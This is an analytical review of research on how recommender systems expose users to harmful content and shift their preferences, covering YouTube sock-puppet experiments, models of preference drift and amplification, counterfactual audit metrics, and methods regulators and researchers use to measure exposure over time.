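On the Homepage, downranking produced a significantly better net change than no intervention in every training group. Its advantage was nearly the same in each, at 1.7 points in the 0% group, 1.5 in the 25% group and 1.4 in the 50% group. Li and colleagues emphasise the 25% group, where downranking turned a rise of 0.6 points into a fall of 0.9. They also report that it cut the worsening in the 0% group by 67% and increased the improvement in the 50% group by 81%. These percentages differ mainly because the untreated groups changed by different amounts.

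### Why net change missed the effects on Up-Next

On Up-Next, neither intervention significantly affected net change, but both reduced the cumulative share. In the 25% group, it fell from 1.06% to 0.94% with replacement and to 0.80% with downranking, relative reductions of 11% and 25%. The reduction was significant in all three training groups for downranking and in two for replacement.

The main difference between the two metrics here seems to be precision, since net change uses only each puppet's first and last feeds. For the 25% group on Up-Next, the 95% confidence interval for downranking's effect on net change runs from −0.36 to +0.86 points. With an interval that wide, net change can't reliably detect a reduction of 0.26 points. The intervals for the cumulative shares imply a margin of only about 0.1 points either way. Li and colleagues instead conclude that the two metrics capture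 distinct aspects of effectiveness, which is possible in principle.

Replacement on the Homepage follows the same pattern. It lowered the harmful share in the three training groups by 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 points when measured by net change, and by 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6 points when measured by the cumulative share. The estimates are almost the same, but only the cumulative ones are statistically significant.

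Net change also depends on each group's starting share. Subtracting the published net changes from the final shares gives an average Up-Next starting share of 3.2% for untreated puppets and 2.9% for those assigned to downranking. No intervention had begun by then, so the difference was presumably due to chance. It is about as large as the gap between the two groups at the end, which is why net change shows no benefit from downranking.

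The head start probably didn't matter for long. The untreated puppets began at 3.2% but averaged only about 1.1% over the 30 rounds, so most of the fall must have come early. A lead of 0.3 points that lasted three rounds would change a 30-round average by 0.03 points. The cumulative result is therefore the better evidence that downranking worked on Up-Next. On the Homepage, all three treatments started within 0.1 points of each other, so luck at the start is not a concern.

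The effects are small in absolute terms. If a user in the 25% group opened 30 feeds of 20 videos, then at the cumulative shares in the table, YouTube would recommend about 51 harmful videos on the Homepage without an intervention and 44 with downranking. On Up-Next, it would recommend about six without an intervention and five with downranking. Few users would notice differences of this size, although an experiment with 18,000 puppets can establish them quite firmly.

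### What YouTube offered and what a user would see

Li and colleagues calculated both metrics from YouTube's original recommendations, before the tool altered them, so their "cumulative harmful exposure" counts videos that a protected user might never have seen. It measures whether the tool led YouTube to recommend fewer harmful videos.

The two interventions rank in the opposite order when judged by what appears on the user's own screen. The second row of this table follows from how each tool works, if the classifier's labels are correct.

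| Homepage, round 30 | No intervention | Replacement | Downranking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful share of what YouTube offered | 8.48% | 8.13% | 7.00% |
| Harmful share of what the user would see | 8.48% | 0% | 7.00%, at the bottom of the list |

Replacement removes every flagged video from view but ranks second on the paper's metrics. Steering contributed only 0.35 points (about 4%) of the 8.48-point reduction in the harmful share on the user's screen. Someone who finds violent videos traumatic would surely prefer replacement. Steering matters more if the protection is sometimes off, for example when the user disables the extension. The experiment didn't include such a period, so it can't show whether the improvement would last.

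Trials that measure only what people see can find much larger effects. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports two trials on the neighbourhood network Nextdoor, each with 100,000 users. In the first, the platform hid offensive comments only after someone had reported them, and views of such comments fell by 12%. In the second, it scored posts and comments soon after people wrote them and hid the offensive ones from the newsfeed, and views of offensive posts fell by 95%. A metric that counted the posts available before filtering would have missed most of that reduction, because the offensive posts were still on the platform.

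The most informative design records both what the platform offers and what people watch. Yu, Haroon and colleagues (2024) measured both for news in *Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube*. After tests with 8,600 sock puppets, they gave real users a browser extension that played news videos in a hidden tab every ten minutes for two weeks. Among the 430 people analysed in this group, news rose from 7.9% of recommendations in the week before the treatment to 16.4% during it, and was 19.0% in the week after the extension stopped playing videos. But news made up only 8.7% of what these people watched in that last week, up from 4.5% at the start.

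The study by Yu and colleagues provides evidence that a user-side tool can steer YouTube's recommendations, and that the effect can last at least a week. It's weaker evidence about harmful content, since adding news to someone's history may work differently from keeping harmful videos out of it. The study also shows that a change in what YouTube recommends can be a poor predictor of the change in what people watch.

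### Why did replacement steer YouTube less?

Replacement steered YouTube less well than downranking, even though it should keep every flagged video out of a puppet's history, while downranking only makes such videos less likely to enter it. If a downranked 20-item list has two flagged videos at the bottom, the click rule still picks one of them about 3% of the time. Li and colleagues suggest, without having tested it separately, that replacement did worse because the random substitutes had nothing to do with the puppet's history and so added noise that disrupted the recommendations.

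A simpler explanation is that downranking affects far more clicks than replacement does. It sorts every video in the list, including those below the threshold. A video with a harm score of 0.7 moves towards the bottom under downranking, whereas replacement leaves it where it is. With downranking, the puppet therefore tends to watch whatever the classifier rates as safest, even when the list contains no flagged videos.

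Replacing flagged videos changes what a puppet watches only when the puppet clicks a substitute. If flagged videos are spread evenly through the list and make up about 8% of it, as on the Homepage, a puppet would click a substitute between two and three times in 30 rounds on average. On Up-Next, where they make up about 1%, roughly three-quarters of puppets would never click one. Random substitutes are therefore very unlikely to have added much noise on Up-Next, although they might have on the Homepage.

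Two further conditions would help separate these explanations. The first would move only the flagged videos to the bottom and leave the rest in YouTube's order. If it did much worse than full downranking, the sorting of unflagged videos would explain a good part of downranking's success. The second would replace flagged videos with harmless ones that YouTube had recommended to the same puppet, which would show whether the randomness of the substitutes matters. Downranking may also have had an advantage in the scoring, because the same classifier both sorted the videos and scored the results.

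Without such tests, the experiment supports a narrower conclusion than the paper draws. Full re-sorting by harm score steered YouTube better than random substitution of flagged videos, but the experiment doesn't show whether substitution in general is a poor way to steer a recommender.

### Fading histories and clicks without preferences

The untreated puppets also changed over the 30 rounds. On the Homepage, the harmful share fell by 1.7 points in the 50% group and rose by 2.5 points in the 0% group, so the difference shrank by 4.2 points. Some convergence is to be expected because all untreated puppets chose videos by the same rule once training ended, and each new video diluted the effect of the training history.

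Net change within one group therefore mixes the effect of the intervention with the fading of the training history. For example, more than half of the 3.1-point fall with downranking in the 50% group also happened without any intervention. Comparing treated and untreated puppets with the same training removes this problem.

Other experiments on YouTube also suggest that the influence of old viewing history fades, and that it fades faster in the sidebar beside a video than on the Homepage. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023), Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues had bots copy the viewing of people who watched a lot of far-right content, then switch to the history of someone with moderate tastes. Far-right videos largely disappeared from the sidebar within 30 to 40 videos of the switch, whether the bot had copied 30 or 120 videos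 before it. A few still appeared on the Homepage after 90 videos.

The last video watched can affect YouTube's recommendations more than all the videos before it. In *How Audit Methods Impact Our Understanding of YouTube's Recommendation Systems*, Chandio, Dar and Nithyanand (2024) trained puppets on 32 videos, then showed them one more before collecting recommendations. Switching that last video from fringe to popular changed the average popularity of the recommendations more than switching the whole training set did. This would explain why Up-Next lost most of its harmful recommendations so early in the 30-round experiment.

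After training, the puppets clicked by position, regardless of content. Li and colleagues take the rise in the 0% group as a sign that moderation may fail to protect even users who actively avoid harmful content. The click rule undermines this claim, because those puppets had harmless histories but did nothing to avoid harmful videos afterwards. With a harmful share of about 7%, each untreated puppet would watch about two harmful videos in 30 rounds. Someone who avoids such videos would skip them, and YouTube might then recommend fewer.

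For the 50% group, by contrast, the experiment may overstate how much downranking would help. These are the people with the most harmful histories, and someone who had chosen harmful videos half the time would probably keep looking for them, even at the bottom of a downranked list.

Position probably influences what people choose, so the click rule isn't arbitrary. In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026) had language models play 13,835 Twitter users who could read each post before responding. Two news posts added to a 40-post feed drew about seven times as much engagement when placed at or near the top as when placed at random. The simulation separates the original recommendations from the feed users see, and measures responses to that visible feed. But its feeds were random samples that didn't adapt to the simulated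 users, so it can't show steering. Neither simulation combines a live recommender with users who respond to content.

### No clear difference between kinds of harm

In each of the three categories of harm, neither intervention differed significantly from no intervention. Li and colleagues conclude that the overall reduction was mainly in physical harm, and that YouTube's system responds less to attempts to suppress hate and sexual content.

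The appendix figures give little support for this, because they show each category as a share of harmful videos, not of the feed. These shares add up to 100%, so one category's share can fall only if another's rises. Among untreated Homepage puppets with 0% harmful training, physical harm fell from 69% to 54% of harmful videos, while sexual content rose from 12% to 24% and hate from 18% to 22%. Over the same period, harmful videos' share of the feed rose by 2.5 points. If it started at about 5%, roughly the level the paper gives for this group, physical harm rose from about 3.5% to 4.0% of the feed.

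The null results mean that the interventions didn't detectably change the mix of harmful videos. That is also what would happen if they reduced all three kinds in proportion. Multiplying the average mix at round 30 by the total harmful share gives a rough check for the Homepage:

| Share of Homepage recommendations, round 30 | No intervention | Downranking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Physical harm | 4.4% | 3.7% |
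| Sexual content | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| Hate and harassment | 1.9% | 1.5% |

All three are between 15% and 22% lower with downranking. Physical harm accounts for about half of the total difference, but it was also about half of the harmful content. The paper's cumulative breakdown suggests that downranking reduced physical harm somewhat more than the other categories, so there may be a real difference between them. These rough estimates show no sign that hate or sexual content was resistant to downranking.

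### Signed-out viewing

The puppets kept their cookies but never signed in to YouTube, and researchers disagree about how much this matters. Hosseinmardi and colleagues found in test runs that signed-out browsing affected how closely recommendations matched the viewing history, so they used Google accounts. Chandio and colleagues found no significant difference in the popularity, topics or range of channels of videos recommended to signed-in puppets and to puppets with only cookies. But they compared only four sets of recommendations from each group, and all the puppets were trained on popular videos. They could easily have missed a moderate difference, and they didn't measure harmful content.

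Signing out also prevents a puppet from watching age-restricted videos, according to YouTube's *Age-restricted content*. YouTube may restrict videos such as dangerous challenges that minors could copy, gory footage and provocative dancing, which overlap with the physical and sexual categories in the experiment. Li and colleagues also excluded age-restricted videos from the training histories. The experiment therefore can't show how well either tool would steer recommendations for signed-in adults who watch such videos.

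## What changes when recommendations alter what users want?

The puppets in the YouTube experiment had viewing histories but no tastes that watching videos could change. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) points out that audits with unchanging users can show that engaging with something leads to more recommendations like it, but provide no evidence about persuasion. What real users tend to choose may drift over time. If recommendations cause some of that drift, a platform can influence how much harmful material people seek out even if it never shows them any.

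### When clicks and harm stop lining up

Chee and colleagues make that possibility precise, using the assumption that the platform itself never recommends harmful items.

In their model, a list of numbers *v* describes each item, and a profile *u* of the same length describes the user's tastes. An item's score is e^(*v*·*u*), where *v*·*u* is larger the better the item matches the user. Each round then has three steps:

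1. The platform recommends some harmless items, whose scores add up to *s*.
2. The user accepts with probability p_click = *s* ÷ (*s* + *c*) and picks one of them. A larger *c* means a user who turns down more recommendations.
3. A user who declines picks from everything available, including harmful items, with probabilities proportional to the scores. If harmful items have a share *r* of the total score, then p_harm = (1 − p_click) × *r*.

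The platform wants to maximise p_click − λ × p_harm, where λ is the number of clicks it would give up to prevent one harmful choice. Substituting the formula for p_harm turns this into

p_click × (1 + λ*r*) − λ*r*.

If tastes are fixed, *r* is a constant, and the platform can change only p_click. Maximising clicks then also minimises harm, because every accepted recommendation keeps the user away from where the harmful items are. The best policy is ordinary top-*k* recommendation whatever the value of λ, so a platform that treats tastes as fixed will produce the same feed even if it adds a large harm penalty to its objective.

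This result depends heavily on the assumption that the feed contains nothing harmful. On the YouTube Homepage, about 8% of the videos recommended to untreated puppets were harmful. Some clicks would therefore be on harmful videos, and maximising clicks could increase harm even if users' tastes never changed.

Chee and colleagues then let tastes move. After each round, the new profile is

*u*_next = *b* × *u*_0 + *a* × *v̄* + (1 − *a* − *b*) × *u*,

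where *u*_0 is the user's inherent taste, *v̄* is the average position of the item they choose, *a* is how strongly a choice pulls on the profile, and *b* is how strongly inherent taste pulls it back. The harmful share *r* now depends on where past recommendations have moved the user. The item most likely to get a click today may be one that resembles harmful material, and choosing it makes the harmful material more attractive tomorrow.

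### Three rounds of the update rule

Suppose a profile is a single number and there are three items: a cooking video at −1, an ordinary dieting video at 1, and a video promoting starvation at 2. Only the starvation video is harmful, and the platform never recommends it. The user starts at 0.2, leaning slightly towards dieting. Let *c* = 0.5, *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.1.

If the platform recommends the dieting video, its score is e^0.2 = 1.22, and the user accepts with probability 1.22 ÷ 1.72 = 71%. The starvation video has 42% of the total score, so the chance of a harmful choice is 0.29 × 0.42 = 12%. The average position of the chosen item is 0.99, which moves the profile to 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.59. The table continues the calculation and compares it with a platform that always recommends the cooking video.

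| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Long run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dieting: profile | 0.20 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Dieting: clicks | 71% | 78% | 82% | 84% |
| Dieting: harmful choices | 12.3% | 12.6% | 11.9% | 11.2% |
| Cooking: profile | 0.20 | −0.03 | −0.23 | −0.69 |
| Cooking: clicks | 62% | 67% | 71% | 80% |
| Cooking: harmful choices | 16.0% | 10.5% | 6.7% | 1.8% |

In the first round, the dieting video gets more clicks and causes less harm than the cooking video, as the fixed-taste result predicts. By the second round, it causes more harm than the cooking video. Users accept the dieting video increasingly often, but those who decline it are increasingly likely to pick the starvation video (42% in round 1 and 65% in round 3). These two effects roughly cancel, so the harm in each round stays about the same. After two rounds, the cumulative total is still slightly lower with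 dieting recommendations, at about 25 harmful choices per 100 users compared with 26 or 27 for cooking. After three rounds, it is higher, at 37 compared with 33.

In the long run, recommending the cooking video reduces clicks by about four per 100 rounds and harmful choices by about nine. A platform that considers one harmful choice as bad as losing half a click should recommend it.

The platform wouldn't reach this answer by updating the profile regularly. After a few rounds of dieting videos, the user still prefers the dieting video to the other harmless one, so a platform that refits to current tastes keeps recommending it. This procedure alternates between choosing the best feed for the current profile and recalculating the profile, and Chee and colleagues prove that it can fall short of the best policy by any amount. It treats tastes as fixed each time it chooses a feed, so λ again has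 no effect.

Their own method instead estimates how a small change in the recommendations would alter the profile the user eventually settles on, then adjusts the recommendations to improve the objective at that profile. It therefore optimises only long-run results, like those in the long-run column of the table above. Extra harm before the profile settles, such as the 16.0% in the first round of cooking videos, doesn't count against a policy.

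### The test on film ratings

Chee and colleagues tried the method on MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings. For each of five genres, they took the 100 most-rated films and 100 users, and estimated the starting profiles from real ratings. A film counted as harmful if the parental guide on the film site IMDb rated it "Severe" in any of five categories, including profanity and frightening scenes. They set λ at 100 and recommended one film at a time.

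The method's reported improvement of up to 77% over baselines is for science fiction, where the baseline is a policy that recommends harmless films at random. A fairer comparison is the policy that fits recommendations to each user's starting tastes, as an ordinary recommender would. The last column below is calculated from the published objective values.

| Genre | Harmful choices, random | Harmful choices, starting tastes | Harmful choices, new method | Gain in objective over random | Gain over starting tastes |
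| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Action | 16.2% | 7.1% | 5.5% | 70% | 25% |
| Adventure | 9.5% | 4.8% | 4.1% | 63% | 17% |
| Comedy | 11.6% | 6.2% | 4.5% | 66% | 31% |
| Fantasy | 8.2% | 4.0% | 3.4% | 65% | 20% |
| Science fiction | 12.9% | 5.4% | 3.7% | 77% | 37% |

Most of the advantage over random recommendations comes from recommending films people like. Accounting for drift adds a smaller but consistent improvement. In science fiction, it also raised the click rate from 75% to 81%, so the platform didn't have to give up clicks for safety there. In fantasy, however, the alternating procedure got slightly more clicks than the new method (66% versus 65%) with the same rate of harmful choices.

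The simulated tastes follow the same rule that the method assumes, so the test provides no evidence that real tastes follow it. The size of the benefit depends on how real tastes move. When Chee and colleagues strengthened the pull of inherent taste, every policy had less influence on users and the gap between the policies narrowed.

### Facebook's amplification model

Two of the Meta researchers on that paper had worked on an earlier model in which tastes never settle. In *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021) studied a recommender that estimates how much a user likes each kind of item and updates the estimate after every response. They assumed that users like recommended items slightly more than the system predicts if the predicted score is positive, and slightly less if it is negative.

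Suppose the system gives a video a 62% chance of a positive reaction from a moderately impressionable user. The formula from Kalimeris and colleagues then puts the true chance at about 79%. If the system raises its estimate to 79%, the true chance becomes about 85%. Kalimeris and colleagues prove that the process has only one resting point, where the system predicts no preference, and that any user who starts elsewhere moves further away from it in every round. They call this preference amplification.

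The conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption, since an estimate can never catch up with tastes that always stay ahead of it. In Chee and colleagues' model, which includes a pull back towards inherent taste, the profile can settle. Whether drift keeps growing or levels off therefore depends mostly on the modeller's assumptions, and choosing between them would require data on how people's tastes change.

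The simulations are more informative about prevalence. Kalimeris and colleagues gave simulated users an initial liking for a rare type of problematic item, then varied its share of all items from 1% down to 0.1%. At every level, the system became increasingly likely to recommend these items, because ordinary items that resembled them gradually drew the recommendations towards them. A platform could therefore remove nine-tenths of the problematic items and still have a few users whose feeds fill up with the rest.

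Facebook also tested downranking in a three-week trial of its video recommender. The trial covered users for whom more than 25% of the videos shown in a week were "borderline" nudity, which the platform's rules allow. For 37,000 of these users, the system multiplied the scores of such videos by 0.1, while another 37,000 kept the usual ranking. The treated group saw progressively less borderline content than the control group, and their overall interactions, such as likes and comments, increased by up to 2%. *When do recommender systems amplify user preferences?* (Bhagat, Kalyanaraman and colleagues, 2021), Facebook's own summary, gives the increase as 2%, without the "up to".

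The experiment is good evidence that downranking can reduce exposure among heavily exposed users without reducing engagement on the platform. It's much weaker evidence about tastes, because multiplying a score by 0.1 would reduce exposure even if nobody's preferences changed. The gap between the groups widened over time, which fits a feedback loop, but that could also happen if the treatment took effect gradually. Restoring the usual ranking afterwards would have helped to distinguish these explanations. If treated users had continued to pass over borderline videos once these were back near the top, that would suggest that their tastes had changed.

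A rise in engagement may not be good news. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a field experiment in which a temporary moderation campaign changed what users did, the recommender learned from the new behaviour, and engagement stayed higher after the campaign ended. Facebook treats the extra engagement as a sign of a better experience, while the 2026 paper describes it as a backfire. People may use a feed more because it suits them or because it has become harder to leave, so engagement figures aren't enough to determine which interpretation is right.

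### How far has a system moved someone?

The simplest drift metrics compare a user's behaviour in one period with their behaviour in the next. *MEMOIR* (2026), which proposes a recommender for users with changing tastes, computes three for each person:

- how different the mix of categories is in adjacent periods
- how much their average rating varies between periods
- what fraction of the items in each period are new to them

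The first uses Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. With base-2 logarithms, it is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap.

If dieting videos go from 50% to either 80% or 20% of what someone watches, with cooking making up the rest, the divergence is 0.07. The measure shows the size of the change, but not whether it is for the worse or whether it came from the recommender or from something else, such as a new job or a new baby.

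To isolate the recommender's influence, researchers need an estimate of what the person would have wanted otherwise. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose comparing a user's actual tastes with a baseline they call "safe shifts". Their measure is

induced shift = sum over rounds of (value of the chosen item to the user's current tastes − value of the same item to their baseline tastes).

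If someone now gets 8 units of enjoyment from a video that would have given them 3 under their baseline tastes, that round adds the difference, 5. The paper uses two baselines: the user's tastes at the start, and the tastes they would have developed with a recommender that shows items at random. Carroll and colleagues treat the random recommender as an approximation to having no recommender.

They tested the measure on simulated users with three kinds of system. The first maximises the next click, the second maximises engagement over the whole sequence, and the third does the same but is penalised for moving users away from both baselines.

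| Total value of the items users chose, judged by | Next click | Long-term engagement | Long-term, with penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Current tastes | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Tastes at the start | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Tastes after random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The second system scores best on engagement, but its users ended up choosing things that their original selves would have slightly disliked on balance. The induced shift from starting tastes is 7.49 − (−0.08) = 7.57, twice the 3.72 for the next-click system. For the penalised system it is −0.93, which means the users' original selves would have enjoyed the items more than their current selves did. Because the measure can be negative, it is not a true distance, and large shifts in opposite directions could cancel out to give a value near zero.

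Carroll and colleagues say the penalty lowers engagement slightly. Engagement falls 30% compared with the system the penalty modifies, which few platforms would consider a slight drop, and about 8% compared with the next-click system.

A real platform can't observe tastes, so it would have to infer them. Carroll and colleagues trained a model on logs of what the simulated users were shown and what they chose, then used it to predict how tastes would change under each system. The predictions ranked the systems correctly but overrated the worst one. When they trained the unpenalised long-term system inside this learned simulation, its estimated combined score across the three criteria was 7.17, but its true score was 3.36. For the penalised system, the estimate was 15.15 and the true score was 15.52. An audit based on such a model might identify the worst system but seriously understate how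 bad it was.

In the simulation, the recommender also benefited from manipulating users, because those with certain tastes behaved more predictably and so were easier to engage. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that this won't be true in all real settings. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* calls the causal effect of recommenders on preferences a major open problem, and no later work seems to have solved it.

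More recent proposals still compare against a baseline but add limits. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) suggests capping both the total divergence over a period and the divergence in any single step. The per-step cap could matter to a user who would have time to notice and resist a gradual change but not a sudden one.

### What if the user had behaved differently?

Recommendations and users change each other in a feedback loop. Induced-shift measures cover how recommendations change the user, while counterfactual metrics cover how the user's behaviour changes the recommendations.

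*Counterfactual Metrics for Auditing Black-Box Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns* (Akpinar, Liu and colleagues, 2022) motivates its metrics with the example of an Instagram user who watches only dog videos, even when the app suggests others. A diversity score would flag the feed as a failure, although it's exactly what the user wants. To find out whether the algorithm is responsible for a narrow feed, an auditor has to change the user's behaviour in the data, run the system again and compare the results.

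Their main example is reachability:

reachability of an item = the highest probability that the system recommends it after the user changes at most *B* of their ratings.

A job seeker who wants to change industry has low reachability if they never see relevant vacancies, however they edit their history. Akpinar and colleagues also define stability as the largest change in one person's recommendations when up to *B* other users alter their data, so a large value means the feed is unstable. Instability matters for harm because a small coordinated group might be able to push content into strangers' feeds.

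Reachability could be adapted to harm by measuring the lowest probability of a harmful recommendation that a user can achieve by changing past responses, rather than the highest. Suppose two systems each recommend harmful videos to someone 30% of the time. If changing five past responses would cut the rate to 5% on one system but only to 28% on the other, the user can do much less to avoid harmful videos on the second system, even though the harmful share is the same on both.

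Both metrics measure only one step ahead. Sharma, Gupta and colleagues (2024) extend them to several rounds in *A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns*. The future versions measure what a user could reach by responding differently from now on, and the past versions measure what the system would have shown had the user responded differently earlier. They compared a standard matrix-factorisation recommender, which scores items by matching user and item profiles, with one built on a recurrent neural network. The matrix-factorisation system gave users better reachability but left their feeds more exposed to other people's ratings, so a platform may have to trade some of one kind of control for the other.

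Reachability describes the best result a user could get, which few people would find by trial and error. Akpinar and colleagues suggest averaging over plausible changes instead, which seems closer to real use. Both measures require feeding altered histories into the system. A platform can do this directly, but outsiders have to approximate it with sock puppet accounts that behave in different ways, as in *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026).

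Good reachability also doesn't help people who no longer want to leave. In the three-round example, the users who got dieting videos could have declined them at any time, but by the third round they were less inclined to.

### When is a changed preference a harm?

In that example, users would probably approve of whichever policy they had, because those shown dieting videos come to prefer dieting and those shown cooking videos come to prefer cooking. A researcher who judges each outcome by the tastes it produced would therefore find that neither group objects.

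In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) imagine a user, Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would become a conspiracy theorist and want more if the system showed him some. The first exposure scores −100 points by his tastes at the time, and each later one scores +100 by his new tastes. A system that maximises his total score will convert him if it plans at least three rounds ahead. They argue that recommenders trained to maximise long-term engagement have roughly this objective.

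Judging everything by Bob's original tastes would prevent the conversion. But if he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, a system that serves those tastes will keep him one, and will even draw him back if he begins to change his mind. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which of a person's preferences should count, including their final tastes and the tastes they would have developed without the system. They find that every option either permits some undesirable influence or is so cautious that the system can hardly do anything. The strictest option accepts a policy only if every version of the person would prefer it to inaction, which in Bob's case leaves only inaction.

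They also show that the same points and probabilities can describe influence that looks like manipulation or influence that looks like help. Bob's numbers would be the same for someone who hated exercise and came to love it. Any drift metric therefore needs a judgement from outside the model about which changes are bad, and much of that judgement is made in choosing the baseline.

In the 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues define influence as any departure from how tastes would have evolved had the system done nothing. This is the cleanest definition, but its baseline is the hardest to observe, except in a simulation, where it's easy. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) runs the same simulated travellers with and without a recommender, and calculates the average loss among recommendations that left someone worse off. Even when the system knew the travellers'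 preferences perfectly, it harmed 27.8% of them and benefited 53.4%. The average loss covers only the harmful cases, so it needs to be read alongside their frequency. Otherwise, a system that harms one traveller badly would score worse than one that harms a thousand travellers slightly less.

A "no recommendations" baseline is hard to define on a real platform. YouTube without recommendations would be a search box and a list of subscriptions, many of which users chose because of earlier recommendations. People would also get some of the same content elsewhere. *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (2023) simulates users who choose according to their own preferences and tend to decline niche content even when the system offers it. Using a baseline that ignores such choices would overstate the harm the recommender causes.

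Random recommendations are a practical substitute, but they aren't neutral. When Kovacs and colleagues compared algorithms on fan-fiction data, random recommendations produced the largest increase in content with warnings over what users had read before. Someone who avoids upsetting material is better off with a system that has learned this preference than with random recommendations, and this was true of the least-exposed users in Kalra's experiment.

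A chronological feed is a baseline that platforms can actually offer. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active US users of X to a chronological or an algorithmic feed for seven weeks in 2023. The experiment had 4,965 participants, according to Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism*. Switching from the chronological to the algorithmic feed increased engagement and shifted opinions on current issues in a conservative direction, but didn't change which party people identified with. Switching the other way had no comparable effect.

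The University of St.Gallen attributes this asymmetry to the accounts people followed while the algorithm was on. The algorithm led them to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was switched off, so their chronological feeds still contained posts from accounts it had introduced. A researcher who switched the algorithm off and saw no change might conclude that it had never had an effect. A chronological feed is therefore most useful as a baseline for measuring drift in people who haven't yet used the algorithmic feed, and a mature platform may have few of them.

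A user's starting tastes are an easy baseline to record, but they go out of date. *Constructive Alignment* notes that the right baseline depends on cultural and developmental context. A thirteen-year-old's interests would change a great deal in a year even without a recommender, so most of the drift from last year's tastes would be due to growing up.

*Recommended Selves* (2026) argues for judging changes in preference by a person's second-order desires, meaning what they want to want. Someone may watch a video only because it caught their eye, while wishing they didn't want to. Their clicks look the same as an enthusiastic viewer's, so a system that learns only from behaviour will tend to pull people away from what they endorse. On this view, a changed preference is harmful when the person wouldn't endorse it on reflection, whether or not it is new.

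Some people seem to act on such wishes by using a platform less. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models users who cut back whenever they notice their opinions drifting and finds that this limits drift better than a fixed level of use, at least when everyone else remains passive. A researcher who records only what people choose on the platform would miss this and might mistake resistance for lost interest.

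A system that has changed someone's tastes may also have changed how they answer when asked what they endorse. Bob, once converted, would say that he is glad. Asking in advance avoids this problem, and it works best for specific requests. If a woman has opted out of fertility advertisements, or someone recovering from an eating disorder has blocked dieting videos, that earlier wish is a strong baseline, and a later click is weak evidence that they have changed their mind. Earlier preferences are a much weaker baseline for tastes that nobody thought to rule out, such as a growing interest in politics. In those cases it seems safer to report drift against two or three baselines, and to distrust a result that appears under only one of them.

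## How can researchers observe exposure over time?

Every measure of drift or cumulative exposure needs a record of what the same person saw over many sessions. Researchers can run sock puppets, ask people to donate their data, simulate users, or use the platform's logs.

The UK regulator Ofcom commissioned a comparison of such methods in 2022. In *Evaluating recommender systems in relation to the dissemination of illegal and harmful content* (2023), Howard, Neudert and colleagues scored each method from 1 to 10, based on published research and interviews with experts. They warn against reading much into any single score, but the relative scores are useful. In the table, "set-up" covers the staff, data and equipment a method needs, and "cost" is the cost of each use after that.

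| Method | Records across sessions | Cannot show | Validity | Set-up | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sock puppets | Everything recommended to an invented user | How real people would respond | 3.5 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| Browser extensions on volunteers' computers | What volunteers see and choose in that browser | Phone apps, and people who refuse to take part | 6.5 | 8.0 | 9.5 |
| Simulation of a whole platform | Everything, under any system the researcher wants to try | Whether real people behave that way | 3.0 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
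| Statistical analysis of platform data | What the platform showed each user, and their responses | Other platforms, and effects on the person | 7.5 | 7.5 | 3.0 |

### Sock puppets in Dublin and Mexico

For *Recommending Toxicity*, Baker, Ging and Andreasen (2024) of Dublin City University set up ten accounts on blank smartphones, five on TikTok and five on YouTube Shorts. On each platform, two accounts searched for stereotypically male interests such as football and gym tips. Two others searched for content from the "manosphere", a network of anti-feminist and male-supremacist communities, using terms such as "Andrew Tate". The fifth was a control that engaged with nothing.

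Each phone went through eight rounds of 50 videos. Between rounds, the researchers searched for a set term, then watched and liked the top five results. They counted a video as toxic if it fell into one of four categories: alpha masculinity, misogyny, reactionary right-wing content or conspiracy theories. The table shows averages across the four active accounts on each platform.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | All |
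| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TikTok, toxic share | 0.5% | 3% | 12.5% | 26% | 47% | 56% | 61% | 71.5% | 34.7% |
| YouTube Shorts, toxic share | 6.5% | 48% | 61% | 49% | 85% | 86% | 82% | 74.5% | 61.5% |

The paper's summary gives higher last-round figures, 76% and 78%, which don't match its results for each account. Net change is almost the same on both platforms, at 71 points on TikTok and 68 on YouTube Shorts, but cumulative exposure is very different because YouTube's feed changed much sooner. The average account saw about 139 toxic videos out of 400 on TikTok and 246 on YouTube Shorts.

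These numbers depend heavily on the researchers' behavior. They watched and liked every problematic video that appeared, including on the football-and-gym accounts. The experiment therefore measures how quickly each system responds to a user who likes all such videos. That probably explains why the football-and-gym accounts on TikTok saw about as much toxic content as the manosphere accounts (36.6% and 32.5%). A boy who scrolled past the first few of these videos might have had a very different feed by round eight.

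The earliest exposures depend less on this rule. Two YouTube accounts, both registered to 18-year-olds, received manosphere videos within about two minutes, before the researchers had searched for anything. But the study used only one account for each combination of platform, age and interest, so differences between ages or interests could easily be due to chance.

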